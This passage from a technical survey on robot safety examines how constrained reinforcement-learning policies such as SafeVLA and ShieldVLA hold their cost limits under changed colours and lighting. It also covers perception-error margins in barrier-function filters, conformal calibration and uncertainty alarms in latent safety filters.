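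The number of trials limits what any of these tests can establish. The confidence interval that Kim and colleagues report for 20 successful lifts in 20 trials extends down to a true success rate of about 80%. To show with 95% confidence that a filter fails in fewer than 1% of trials, an engineer would need about 300 independent trials without a failure.

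## The same camera in a changed scene

A policy that passed every check in the laboratory may later have to drive through a repainted room or one lit by a different lamp. Since the image size stays the same, an engineer can run the frozen policy there and count its violations.

### How SafeVLA learns its limit

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from SPOC, a vision-language-action model (VLA) for household robots, trained by imitation in simulated houses. The robot receives a written instruction and colour images from two cameras, one facing the direction of travel and the other showing the arm. It chooses among 20 actions, such as moving 20 cm or turning 30 degrees. Its network also takes in the last 100 steps, so it has the memory that the camera agents in CRAX lacked.

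The researchers then trained this model further with reinforcement learning. They counted five kinds of violation: colliding in a tight corner, hitting something the robot saw earlier but no longer sees, disturbing fragile items, knocking down a precariously placed object, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation counts as 1. Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three tasks: finding an object (navigation), picking one up, and doing both (fetching).

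Training uses the Lagrangian method of the first section with one practical addition, a division by 1 + λ:

policy update = (push towards reward − λ · push towards cost) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0, only reward counts. At λ = 3, the weights are one quarter for reward and three quarters for cost. Without the division, a large λ would also make every update larger, which can destabilise training.

Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a version of the same model fine-tuned for task success alone. In navigation, FLaRe's cost settled at about 11.6 per episode, so the limit was about 2.32. In houses held out from training, SafeVLA found the object in 86.5% of episodes at an average cost of 1.85, while FLaRe found it in 82.2% at an average cost of 12.4. SafeVLA's average cost therefore stayed under the limit in new floor plans, as long as the simulator rendered them in the usual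 way.

### Repainted rooms

Zhang and colleagues next changed the scene's appearance. "Colour" repaints floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings. "Light" changes the brightness and tint of lamps and daylight. "Material" gives objects and furniture new textures. The table gives the success rate first, then the cost.

| | Navigation | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original look | 0.865 / 1.85 | 0.928 / 0.37 | 0.637 / 8.98 |
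| Colour | 0.804 / 3.10 | 0.902 / 1.82 | 0.602 / 15.34 |
| Light | 0.833 / 2.49 | 0.928 / 0.69 | 0.605 / 8.52 |
| Material | 0.839 / 2.98 | 0.916 / 0.64 | 0.653 / 8.24 |
| All three | 0.817 / 3.21 | 0.903 / 0.41 | 0.589 / 12.50 |

The authors conclude that the safety benefits are largely preserved. Measured against FLaRe in ordinary rooms, this is fair, since a navigation cost of 3.21 is still only about a quarter of 12.4. Measured against the limit the policy trained under, it is not: all four changes pushed navigation above 2.32. For fetching, 20% of FLaRe's cost is about 8.7, so the policy was slightly over its limit even before anyone repainted the room. (The paper's main results give the original fetching cost as 8.08 instead of 8.98, which would put it just under.)

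Repainting did more damage than new textures on the objects, even though it left the mugs, stoves and furniture unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the policy had learned to judge space partly from the usual look of walls and floors. The walls are still in the picture, so the failure comes from unfamiliar input, not missing information.

The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. The average number of violations when picking up rose nearly fivefold with new colours, from 0.37 to 1.82, but hardly at all when all three changes were made together, which is hard to explain by perception. Over 171 test scenes, that rise is about 250 extra violations. An episode can last 600 steps, so one robot stuck against a wall could have caused most of them.

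In navigation, Zhang and colleagues also tried two cruder changes to the image. Random noise raised the cost to 2.64 and flipping the image raised it to 3.54, both again above the limit.

The demonstration on a real robot avoided the problem with a perception module, in which pretrained vision models converted the camera images into object positions and orientations for the policy to use. The robot avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, though the paper gives no violation counts. Because the policy did not work from the images themselves, the demonstration does not test whether the policy tolerates unfamiliar ones.

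### An independent test

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, September 2026) tested SafeVLA alongside its own method. The tasks were Safety-CHORES navigation and fetching, plus one in which a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, drives to a coloured ball and incurs a cost on every step it spends within 0.6 m of a cylinder. Training never included the test colours (purple, teal and dark green on the TurtleBot task) or the two test lighting conditions, dim and warm. Each variant had 200 episodes, with all weights frozen.

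The table again lists success, then cost. The definition of success is stricter here, because an episode succeeds only if the robot reaches its goal without any violations.

| | TurtleBot | Navigation | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA, original look | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.34 / 8.98 |
| SafeVLA, new colours | 0.29 / 22.6 | 0.54 / 3.42 | 0.31 / 15.1 |
| SafeVLA, new lighting | 0.30 / 22.7 | 0.59 / 2.33 | 0.32 / 8.33 |
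| SafeVLA, both | 0.30 / 22.7 | 0.56 / 3.27 | 0.30 / 12.7 |
| ShieldVLA, original look | 0.54 / 6.9 | 0.68 / 1.44 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
| ShieldVLA, new colours | 0.51 / 7.8 | 0.70 / 1.17 | 0.45 / 6.20 |
| ShieldVLA, new lighting | 0.59 / 5.7 | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.45 / 6.33 |
| ShieldVLA, both | 0.51 / 10.7 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.45 / 7.18 |

New colours raised SafeVLA's cost by 55% on the TurtleBot task, 88% in navigation and 68% in fetching, while its success rate fell by only 0.03 to 0.05. Tayal and Nambi had an interest in showing a rival's weaknesses, but their costs for SafeVLA are very close to those in the SafeVLA paper. The larger sample also answers the worry that one stuck robot could account for the increase, because a rise of 1.6 per episode over 600 navigation episodes with new colours amounts to about 960 extra violations.

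The exception is fetching under new lighting, where the cost fell slightly, from 8.98 to 8.33. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar dip. ShieldVLA's fetching cost varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.58, so a fall of 0.65 probably isn't a real change. New lighting can still do harm, since it hurt SafeVLA on the TurtleBot task as much as new colours did.

A constraint went from satisfied to broken only in navigation. SafeVLA's cost was 1.82 in the original scenes, under the limit of 2.32, but it exceeded the limit in all three altered conditions, though by only 0.01 with new lighting. Tayal and Nambi's settings for the TurtleBot task list a budget of 3, but neither method met it even with the original colours.

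### High success and many collisions

In navigation, new colours nearly doubled the cost while hardly changing the strict success rate, because the robot failed only slightly more often but did more harm when it failed. The strict definition counts any episode with a violation as a failure, so all of the cost falls in failed episodes. These made up 41% of episodes with the original look and had an average cost of 4.4. With new colours, they made up 46% and had an average cost of 7.4. The success rate does not show the added harm, because it treats one brush against a door the same as fifty.

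A success rate alone shows even less about safety. The SafeVLA paper reports that its agent reached the object in 86.5% of navigation episodes, while Tayal and Nambi found that it did so without a violation in 59%. If both figures describe the same behaviour, nearly a third of the successful episodes were unsafe before anyone changed the images.

Other benchmarks find similar gaps between success and safety without any visual shift. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) covers fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90%, yet 18–28% of their episodes were unsafe. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) reports contact in 38.5–56.8% of successful episodes for robots that follow written directions through buildings. Much of the robustness literature records only success under altered images, so even its baseline success rates count episodes with collisions as successes.

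A few recent studies measure harm while changing what the camera sees. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 simulated scenarios with hot pans, fragile objects and table edges, and alters the rendered images while keeping the physics the same. The safety cost starts to accumulate before the robot breaks a rule. If the arm must stay 5 cm from a vase and the warning zone extends 3 cm beyond that, passing at 6 cm is allowed but adds to the cost. The study also classifies every episode as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure, which distinguishes a robot that gives up without causing harm from one that gives up after breaking something.

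Lyu and colleagues found that changes to the images or the physical layout degraded safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instruction. Weaker models failed more dangerously. The models had been trained to do tasks, with no cost limit, so the results are more about visual safety in general than about whether a learned constraint survives. The visual levels are also cumulative, and the later ones move the viewpoint and block part of the view, so a rise in cost at those levels can come from missing information as well as from unfamiliar images.

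Neither test of SafeVLA moved the camera, which may be harder to handle than the changes they did make. According to *CoRe-VLA* (2026), some models that tolerate changes in lighting and image noise remain sensitive to a shifted camera. A policy that has learned to judge distances from one camera position may misjudge them from another.

### Why ShieldVLA held up better

ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA in every cell of the table. It stayed within the cost limits of 2.32 for navigation and 8.67 for fetching under all the visual changes, and its navigation cost fell.

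The method uses the safety Bellman equation from the previous section to train a safety critic, which estimates how safe the worst moment ahead will be. When the critic rates the policy's action as safe, the method updates the policy only to increase reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to raise the action's safety value. SafeVLA, by contrast, weighs reward against cost with the same λ in every state.

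The critic's labels come from a separate vision-language model, which scores each frame on several questions. For the TurtleBot, these include how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room remains to steer around it. A weighted sum of the scores gives a severity. A simple statistical model, fitted to whether anything unsafe happened in each episode, converts that severity into a safety margin.

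Tayal and Nambi attribute the robustness to the critic, whose values they say become more conservative when the visual input is uncertain, so that the gate fires earlier and steers the policy into recovery. They contrast this with SafeVLA's multiplier, which cannot adjust itself after training. But the gate as they define it selects training updates, and they state that the finished policy runs alone with no runtime shield, so the gate cannot fire during the test. Some wording in their appendix refers to shielding filters, so they may have had a filter in mind. Even if the critic did run during the test, it is an ordinary network with no measure of uncertainty, and its value could as easily rise as fall on an unfamiliar image.

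A simpler explanation would be that ShieldVLA started with more room below the limit. That cannot be the whole story either. Had its navigation cost grown by the same 88% as SafeVLA's under new colours, it would have reached 2.7 and broken the limit. On the TurtleBot task the comparison comes out differently. With new colours and lighting together, both methods' costs rose by about 55%, so there ShieldVLA was safer after the change only because it had been safer before. (An appendix describes this combined condition as an average over the single changes, but 10.7 is higher than both 7.8 and 5.7, so it must be a joint change.)

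In an ablation run only with the original colours, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but replaced the gate with a penalty applied through a multiplier. The TurtleBot cost was 7.8, compared with 6.9 for the gate and 14.6 for SafeVLA. Most of the reduction in cost therefore came with the critic and its labels, while the gate mainly improved success, from 0.33 to 0.54. Repeating the ablation with new colours, and recording the critic's values for the same positions before and after repainting, would show whether the proposed mechanism exists.

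### Why a good policy sits close to its limit

A theory that predates these large models explains why small changes in observation can make an agent break a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, call a problem tempting if some policy that breaks the limit earns more reward than the best policy that keeps it. They prove that the optimal policy in such a problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit d, which leaves no margin.

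Suppose a cautious policy earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 20, the cost limit is 25, and a reckless policy earns 150 at a cost of 120. An agent that chooses the reckless policy at random in 5% of episodes has an average cost of 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 120 = 25 and earns 102.5 on average, so the cautious policy was not optimal. A perfect learner will raise its reward in this way until its average cost reaches the limit. Any change in observation that adds even a little cost will then break the constraint.

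How much can a change add? Let ε be the largest change in the observation, L the rate at which the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, C the highest cost of one step, γ the discount factor, and p the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step. For a policy that meets its limit d, Liu and colleagues prove

cost ≤ d + 2LεC · ( 1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)² ) · ( p + γ/(1−γ) )

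The extra term is zero if the observation does not change or if the policy always acts the same way. It grows as the policy becomes more sensitive to changes in the observation. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the extra cost is at most about 28 if L·ε is 0.001. If L·ε is 0.01, the bound is almost 1,000, which is uninformative because no policy can incur a discounted cost above 100. Repainting a wall changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, far too much for the bound to be useful. The theory gives a reason to prefer smooth policies and to keep the agent away from hazards, but it does not guarantee that the agent will satisfy its constraints in a room of a new colour.

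Liu and colleagues tested policies trained with a form of PPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots. In Car-Run, a car earns reward for speed but must stay between two lines and under a speed limit. In Car-Circle, a car earns reward for driving round a circle wider than the permitted area. The researchers searched for the most harmful change to the observation that shifted each number by at most 0.05. The table gives reward, then cost.

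| | Car-Run, unaltered | Car-Run, worst case | Car-Circle, unaltered | Car-Circle, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 38.6 |
| Training with random noise | 557 / 0.0 | 584 / 184 | 430 / 0.1 | 289 / 70.9 |
| Training with worst-case changes | 506 / 0.0 | 553 / 0.0 | 270 / 0.0 | 264 / 1.4 |

In Car-Run, the altered observations raised both reward and cost, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the car was doing better. The car's cost was close to zero under the original observations, which shows that a low cost there does not by itself keep the cost low when observations change. For example, a car that always drives just below the speed limit incurs no cost until it misreads its speed.

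Training with worst-case changes almost removed the problem, but reduced the reward by 10% in Car-Run and 40% in Car-Circle. Training with random noise gave no protection. This matters less for changes that aren't designed to cause a crash, such as a repainted wall, but it shows that a policy can tolerate many random changes and still fail on a particular one.

Later work disagrees about the best defence. Liu and colleagues found that penalising the policy for changing its actions under altered observations worked poorly, and that training on the worst cases worked well. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that such a penalty reduced cost, while training on the worst cases gave inconsistent protection. *TCRL* (2026) addresses changes that are linked from one moment to the next. It trains a network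 to estimate the worst-case cost directly, so the learner does not have to construct the harmful observations.

### Varying the pictures during training

If unfamiliar pictures cause the failure, the natural remedy is to make more kinds of picture familiar. Data augmentation alters training images at random, for instance in colour, brightness or sharpness, while the correct action stays the same. Domain randomisation makes such changes inside the simulator, before it renders the image. One can also add a term to the training loss that penalises the policy for reacting to the alteration:

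‖π(o) − π(T(o))‖²

Here o is the original image, T(o) the altered one, and π(·) the action the policy chooses.

SafeVLA clearly benefits from varied training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simplified one-room scenes without the special hazards, its navigation cost rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success fell from 0.865 to 0.645. The experiment removed varied rooms and dangerous situations together, so it does not show how much of the decline came from appearance. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) describes randomised scenes and multiple camera views as effective against visual shift but data-intensive.

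An alteration is only safe if it leaves the hazard recognisable and the right action unchanged. In Safety Gym, colour distinguishes a hazard zone from other objects, so scrambling all colours would remove information that the policy needs. *TipDex-VTLA* (2026) mentions ChromaGuard, a method intended to be robust to lighting while preserving the colours that matter for the task. Zooming is risky because it changes how far away objects appear. The pillar from the second section is 6.4 pixels wide at 2 m. Enlarging the picture by 10% makes it 7 pixels wide, as it would be at 1.8 m. If the training label is still 2 m, the policy learns to judge distance less precisely. Mirroring an image is harmless only if the program also swaps left and right in the action.

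A policy's cost limit can apply to the average over all appearances or to each appearance separately. Suppose training includes ten wall colours, and the policy has a cost of 1 with nine of them and 12 with the tenth. The average is 2.1, which satisfies a limit of 2.32 although the policy is dangerous in every room of the tenth colour. A separate limit for each appearance would prevent this, but there would be more multipliers to adjust and fewer episodes for each.

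Augmentation can also cause harm. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) examines VLAs whose camera images go black or stop updating. Training with blacked-out images restored task success in some conditions but increased unintended contact or the disturbance of objects in others. A policy that learns to finish the task despite black images has partly learned to move without seeing. Stopping may be better when the camera loses its view, but training only for task success discourages it.

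### When the robot may keep learning

An earlier experiment allowed retraining after the scene changed. In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) trained two robots to travel down a long hallway while avoiding walls, then replaced the walls with poles or with simulated people whose movements came from recordings of human motion. One robot was a simple point-like vehicle and the other, Doggo, had four legs. Both used a 50-by-50-pixel depth camera, which does not record colour, so the new shapes and movements could affect their behaviour but new colours could not.

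The frozen policies did well in three of four cases. The table gives reward, then cost. The training limit corresponds to a cost of 10 over a full 1,000-step episode.

| | Trained from scratch in the new hallway | Trained on walls, then frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, poles | 1090 / 0.4 | 756 / 1000 |
| Point robot, people | 1040 / 16 | 935 / 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 / 1.8 | 877 / 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 / 2.2 | 946 / 3.9 |

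A cost of 1,000 in 1,000 steps means the robot was in contact at every step. Knight and Achiam warn that a robot that has never encountered a round obstacle can get stuck between poles. The low costs among people understate the amount of contact, because a robot incurred a cost only the first time it touched each person. Knight and Achiam imposed that rule because the simulated people could fall on the robot.

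The Doggo robots then adapted to the new hallway with further training, and incurred much less total constraint cost than robots trained there from scratch. That total is the right measure if the new environment is a real warehouse, where each collision during learning does damage. Knight and Achiam attribute the result mostly to the similarity of the two environments.

The network also received its most recent reward and cost as inputs. The robot learned to step back when it received a cost. Without this signal, a small error could leave it leaning against a wall. Its safety therefore depended partly on detecting collisions when they happened rather than seeing them in advance, and a real robot would need a bumper or touch sensor to do the same.

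*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested policies in a diabetes simulator on new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food, while keeping the sensor the same. Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often violated them on the new ones.

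## Safety margins and alarms for perception error

No engineer can retrain a robot for every room and every kind of weather, but a safety filter can leave room for mistakes in perception. In the wall example from the first section, the robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, and a filter limits its speed of approach v. If D̂ is the distance the camera reports, the limit is

v ≤ a (D̂ − 0.5 m), with a = 1 per second

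Suppose the camera always overstates the distance by 0.4 m. At a true distance of 2 m it reports 2.4 m, so the filter permits 1.9 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. A robot that drives at the limit crosses the half-metre line after about 1.6 seconds, still moving at 0.4 m/s, and comes to rest 0.1 m from the wall. The rule itself is correct and keeps the reported distance above 0.5 m.

Subtracting a margin of 0.4 m from every reading corrects this, and the robot stops at 0.5 m again. If fog then raises the error to 0.7 m, the robot breaks its constraint by stopping 0.2 m from the wall, although without the margin it would hit the wall at 0.2 m/s. On a clear day with exact readings, the same margin stops the robot 0.9 m away, so it cannot reach a shelf 0.6 m from the wall.

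### A barrier condition with room for error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out the general form of this margin. The ordinary barrier condition requires dh/dt ≥ −α(h). The robot now has to calculate both sides from an estimated state, and the condition becomes

dh/dt − ε(y)·(K₁ + K₂) − ε(y)·K₃·‖u‖ ≥ −α(h)

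Here y is the camera image, ε(y) is the largest error that the state estimate can have for that image, and ‖u‖ is the size of the action. The three constants measure how much a wrong state estimate can distort each part of the calculation:

- K₁ covers the motion that happens whatever the robot does, such as a Segway tipping over.
- K₂ covers the right-hand side, because a wrong position gives a wrong h.
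- K₃ covers the effect of the robot's own action, which can depend on where the robot is.

For the wall, K₁ is zero because the distance doesn't change while the robot stands still. K₃ is also zero because driving at 1 m/s closes the gap at 1 m/s everywhere. K₂ is 1 per second. The condition then reduces to v ≤ a (D̂ − 0.5 m − ε), which is the simple margin from before.

K₃ matters when the robot passes an obstacle at an angle. It then approaches the obstacle at v·cos θ, where θ is the obstacle's bearing. A bearing error of 0.1 radians can change its approach speed by up to 0.1 m/s if the robot drives at 1 m/s, and by up to 0.2 m/s at 2 m/s. The last term therefore restricts large actions more than small ones.

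The margin can vary because ε depends on the image. For the 0.4 m wide pillar in the second section, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by almost 0.4 m when the pillar is 2 m away, but by only 2 cm at 0.5 m, where the pillar is 25.6 pixels wide. A robot with a variable margin can therefore slow down early and still come close to the pillar.

If the condition holds at every moment, the robot never leaves the safe set. This guarantee requires an error bound that holds at every safe state, whereas machine learning researchers usually report average errors. The theorem also assumes that each image determines the state uniquely, which excludes cases such as a pedestrian hidden behind a pillar, and that the image is a fixed function of the state. Fog or a new lamp changes that function, so a bound measured before the change no longer applies.

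A large ε can also leave no action that satisfies the condition. The wall robot can always reverse, but a Segway has to keep acting to stay upright. In practice, Dean and colleagues let the program violate the condition at a high penalty when it finds no other solution, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

In a test on a simulated Segway, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from camera images. The robust filter assumed an error of at most 0.2. From the same starting point, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so the filter tolerated an error slightly above its assumed bound in that run.

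### Margins that grow in unfamiliar scenes

A fixed bound of 0.4 m fails in fog because nothing tells the filter that the error has grown. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, make the margin depend on a measure of how unfamiliar the image is:

margin = φ × uncertainty score

φ is the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score in familiar data with known true states. If the error in clear weather is at most 0.1 m at a score of 1, φ is 0.1 m, and a score of 7 in fog gives a margin of 0.7 m. The method needs no data from fog, but it relies on the error growing no faster than the score.

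One way to compute the score is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their estimates disagree. Another method, SCOD, needs only one network and compares its sensitivity on a new image with its sensitivity on the training data.

Yun and Azizan first tested the margins on a simulated race car that estimated an obstacle's position from a lidar scan. Training included only small circular obstacles. The test obstacles were much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each row of the table comes from 1,000 runs.

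| | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both adaptive margins prevented every collision, but the margin based on several networks left the car stuck in two thirds of the runs. Its score rose so sharply on unfamiliar shapes that the filter blocked almost everything.

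The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a colour camera and a controller that steered it towards an obstacle. Without a margin, the robot collided in 2% of 100 trials when the obstacle was a sphere in a high-contrast scene, and in 97% when it was a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated fog. With either adaptive margin, it never collided. This is the clearest evidence that a filter can stay safe under a visual shift. However, the robot had no goal to reach, so the result does not show how much useful movement the filter blocked. The test also did not include a filter with a fixed margin, which might have prevented some of the collisions.

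In the race car test, SCOD's interval for the distance contained the true distance only 21% of the time, so the assumption behind the margins' guarantee usually failed. The car still avoided collisions, perhaps because many of the errors were harmless. Yun and Azizan therefore claim only empirical assurance, much as Yoo and colleagues do for the velocity margin in their distilled filter.

The filter can learn how perception goes wrong in bad weather if an engineer can collect data in those conditions. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) did this for a simulated car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They recorded true and perceived states under 20 weather settings and trained a network to turn each perceived state into a set of possible true states. The car then acted on the riskiest state in that set.

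The tests covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe with exact readings, but all 45 with rain or fog were unsafe with learned perception. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, though they took 2.8% longer on average than with exact readings. In the other 12, the true state was outside the set at some point.

Acting on the riskiest state works only if the action is also safe in the other possible states. Braking for a car that may be close is also safe if that car turns out to be far ahead, as long as nobody is close behind. But if the robot does not know which edge of the lane it is near, steering away from one edge may take it over the other.

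### What conformal calibration guarantees

When no one knows the worst possible error, an engineer can choose a margin from held-out examples using conformal calibration, the method that set the threshold in the rice experiment. For the wall robot, the engineer could record the camera's errors on 99 images with known distances and use the 95th smallest error as the margin, which might be 0.4 m.

If a new image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the recorded errors. The error therefore has a 95% chance of being at most 0.4 m. The same reasoning works for any perception network, even a poor one, whatever the shape of its error distribution.

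The calibration requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. Fog breaks this requirement. If every error in fog is 0.7 m, a smaller margin calibrated to cover 95% of errors in clear weather covers none of them. The calculation does not detect the change, because it uses only data recorded in clear weather.

Coverage of 95% is also too low for a rule that must hold at every step. If a robot takes ten pictures a second, its perception error would exceed the margin about once every two seconds. Successive images are not exchangeable, because the robot's last position determines what it sees next, so some methods treat each complete run as a single example.

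Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that conformal safety guarantees "collapse" once the environment changes, and propose a version designed to withstand such changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also names hardware wear and sensor drift as causes. Corrections exist in theory, but they usually require knowing how much more or less likely each kind of observation has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that this is hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, such as those of camera images.

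A simpler measure is to train the perception network on more conditions from the start. *VISION-SLS* (2026) trained a real robot's perception network on 1,096 images taken under varying lighting, and a constant error bound then covered 99.8% of the errors along the robot's path. This doesn't help with conditions missing from the training images.

### When a world model imagines a safe outcome

A latent safety filter relies on a world model's predictions as well as on the current image, so wrong predictions can also make it fail. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that has to avoid a purple rectangle. The training data contained no images of the car inside the rectangle. When the model had to predict the result of driving in, it produced a sequence in which the car jumped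 to a safe place elsewhere.

The model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking ones, since it has learned to produce only those. A filter trained on these predictions therefore classifies driving into the rectangle as safe. Training can make the problem worse, because the fallback policy learns to choose the action with the highest predicted safety and so may favour actions whose danger the model fails to predict. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for adopting UNISafe, a remedy developed by Seo and colleagues.

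UNISafe adds a group of small networks that each predict the next latent state from the current latent state and the proposed action. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and the alarm score u measures their disagreement:

u = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. Suppose two networks predict whether a block will fall. If both give it a 50% chance, their average has the same entropy as each prediction, so u is zero even though the outcome is uncertain. If one gives it a 100% chance and the other 0%, each prediction has zero entropy but their average does not, and u is about 0.69. High disagreement suggests that the networks lack training data for this situation.

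The score has to depend on both the action and the state. A score based only on the predicted state would miss the jumping car, because the car's final position looks ordinary.

Seo and colleagues then make the alarm part of the constraint. The filter from the earlier section used a number ℓ(z) that is negative in a failure. They replace it with

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where ε is now the alarm threshold and κ is a positive constant. With ℓ = 0.8, ε = 1, u = 1.5 and κ = 1, the result is −0.5. The filter treats this unfamiliar situation as a failure even though the classifier considers it safe. Because the new number enters the safety Bellman equation, the robot also learns to avoid situations from which it could no longer get back to familiar ones.

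Conformal calibration on familiar runs sets the alarm threshold ε. This limits how often the alarm sounds in ordinary situations but does not guarantee that it will sound in unfamiliar ones.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each method ran from 1,000 random starting positions.

| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
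|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without an alarm | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Alarm that also reacts to randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and slightly increased the success rate, but it overrode more than a third of the actions. The alarm in the last row uses a simpler measure of disagreement that does not separate randomness from lack of knowledge. It prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

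The benefit also depends on the policy the filter supervises. With a policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, the filter without an alarm raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered it to 15%, with 28% of attempts unfinished.

On a real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. All the sequences were dangerous, so this test does not measure needless interventions, and a filter that stopped the arm every time would presumably have scored better. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the robot could still make the careful movements that the game requires.

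### When all the networks agree on a wrong answer

These experiments mostly tested unfamiliar actions and physical situations. For unfamiliar images, Seo and colleagues give only illustrative examples and report no rates. When they changed the colour of the target block, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. More drastic changes to the scene pushed disagreement above the threshold, and the robot stopped. Their method assumes that no visual distractions appear during operation.

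The alarm can also stay silent when the model is wrong. Cao and Bansal let a simulated car drive through a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned the old speed, so their disagreement stayed low and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state that the encoder computes from the next image. They use the collected errors to set the size of a region around each new prediction, then take the lowest safety value in that region. In the slippery zone the errors grew, the region expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time.

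To set the size of the region, they adjust a level αₜ after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ (α − missₜ)

Here α is the target share of misses, λ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the error fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. A lower level produces a larger region. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

This adaptive version doesn't require new data to resemble old data. With these settings, the share of misses over 1,000 steps must be within about 2 percentage points of 10%, but over 100 steps it can differ by 19 points. The guarantee also covers only the total number of misses, which could all occur as the robot approaches the wall. Cao and Bansal also limit the size of the region to exclude meaningless latent states. The guarantee for this limit again assumes that the new run resembles the calibration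 runs.

The method also cannot detect every perception error. If a camera always overstates the distance by 0.4 m and the robot moves forward 0.1 m, the reading drops by 0.1 m, as predicted. Each reading matches the prediction made from the previous one, even though all of them are wrong.

### False alarms and safe fallbacks

Each of these methods has a setting that determines how much work is lost to avoid collisions. In the race car test, Yun and Azizan excluded unusual examples when they calculated φ. Including them roughly doubled the distance margin and reduced the share of runs that reached the goal from 96% to 28%. Neither version had any collisions in this test. For the Jenga robot, the calibration allows false alarms on up to 10% of the steps in an ordinary run, and on more than that in one run out of ten. People may respond to these interruptions by raising the threshold or turning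 the filter off.

When an alarm sounds, the robot needs a safe backup policy to follow. A state is recoverable if, from there, the backup policy can avoid failure and bring the robot to a place where it stays safe. Mootz and colleagues prove that a calibrated filter limits the risk of leaving the recoverable states only if its backup policy keeps the robot within them.

Whether a robot with weak brakes can stop in time depends on how early the alarm sounds. At 2 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second, it needs 2 m to stop. If the alarm sounds when the robot is 1.5 m from a wall, it hits the wall at 1 m/s even under full braking. To prevent this, the robot has to limit its speed before perception fails, so that it can stop within the space it has already found to be clear. With 1.5 m of clear floor, the limit is about 1.7 m/s.

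A robot can brake without a camera, but the fallback policy in a latent safety filter needs one because it chooses its actions from the same latent state that may have triggered the alarm. Seo and colleagues warn that in such cases the policy may act randomly or make matters worse, so they check the fallback action too. If the networks' predictions of its outcome also disagree, the robot stops and asks a person for help.

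Stopping is a suitable fallback for a robot arm beside a Jenga tower, but not for a Segway, which falls over when its motors stop. It would also have been the wrong response in the wax experiment, where leaving the pan in place caused the overheating. A better fallback would have been to lift the pan off the hotplate with a fixed movement, which the arm can perform without knowing the temperature.

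## Perception and rule-keeping in autonomous driving

A robot arm can often stop when its camera fails, but a car at freeway speed needs time and a safe place to stop. The car must also follow rules besides avoiding collisions, many of which depend on recognising a sign, a traffic light or a row of cones. Simulators provide the most controlled evidence on how well rule-keeping transfers to a car with ordinary sensors, while regulators' files document failures on real roads.

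### Experts that know too much

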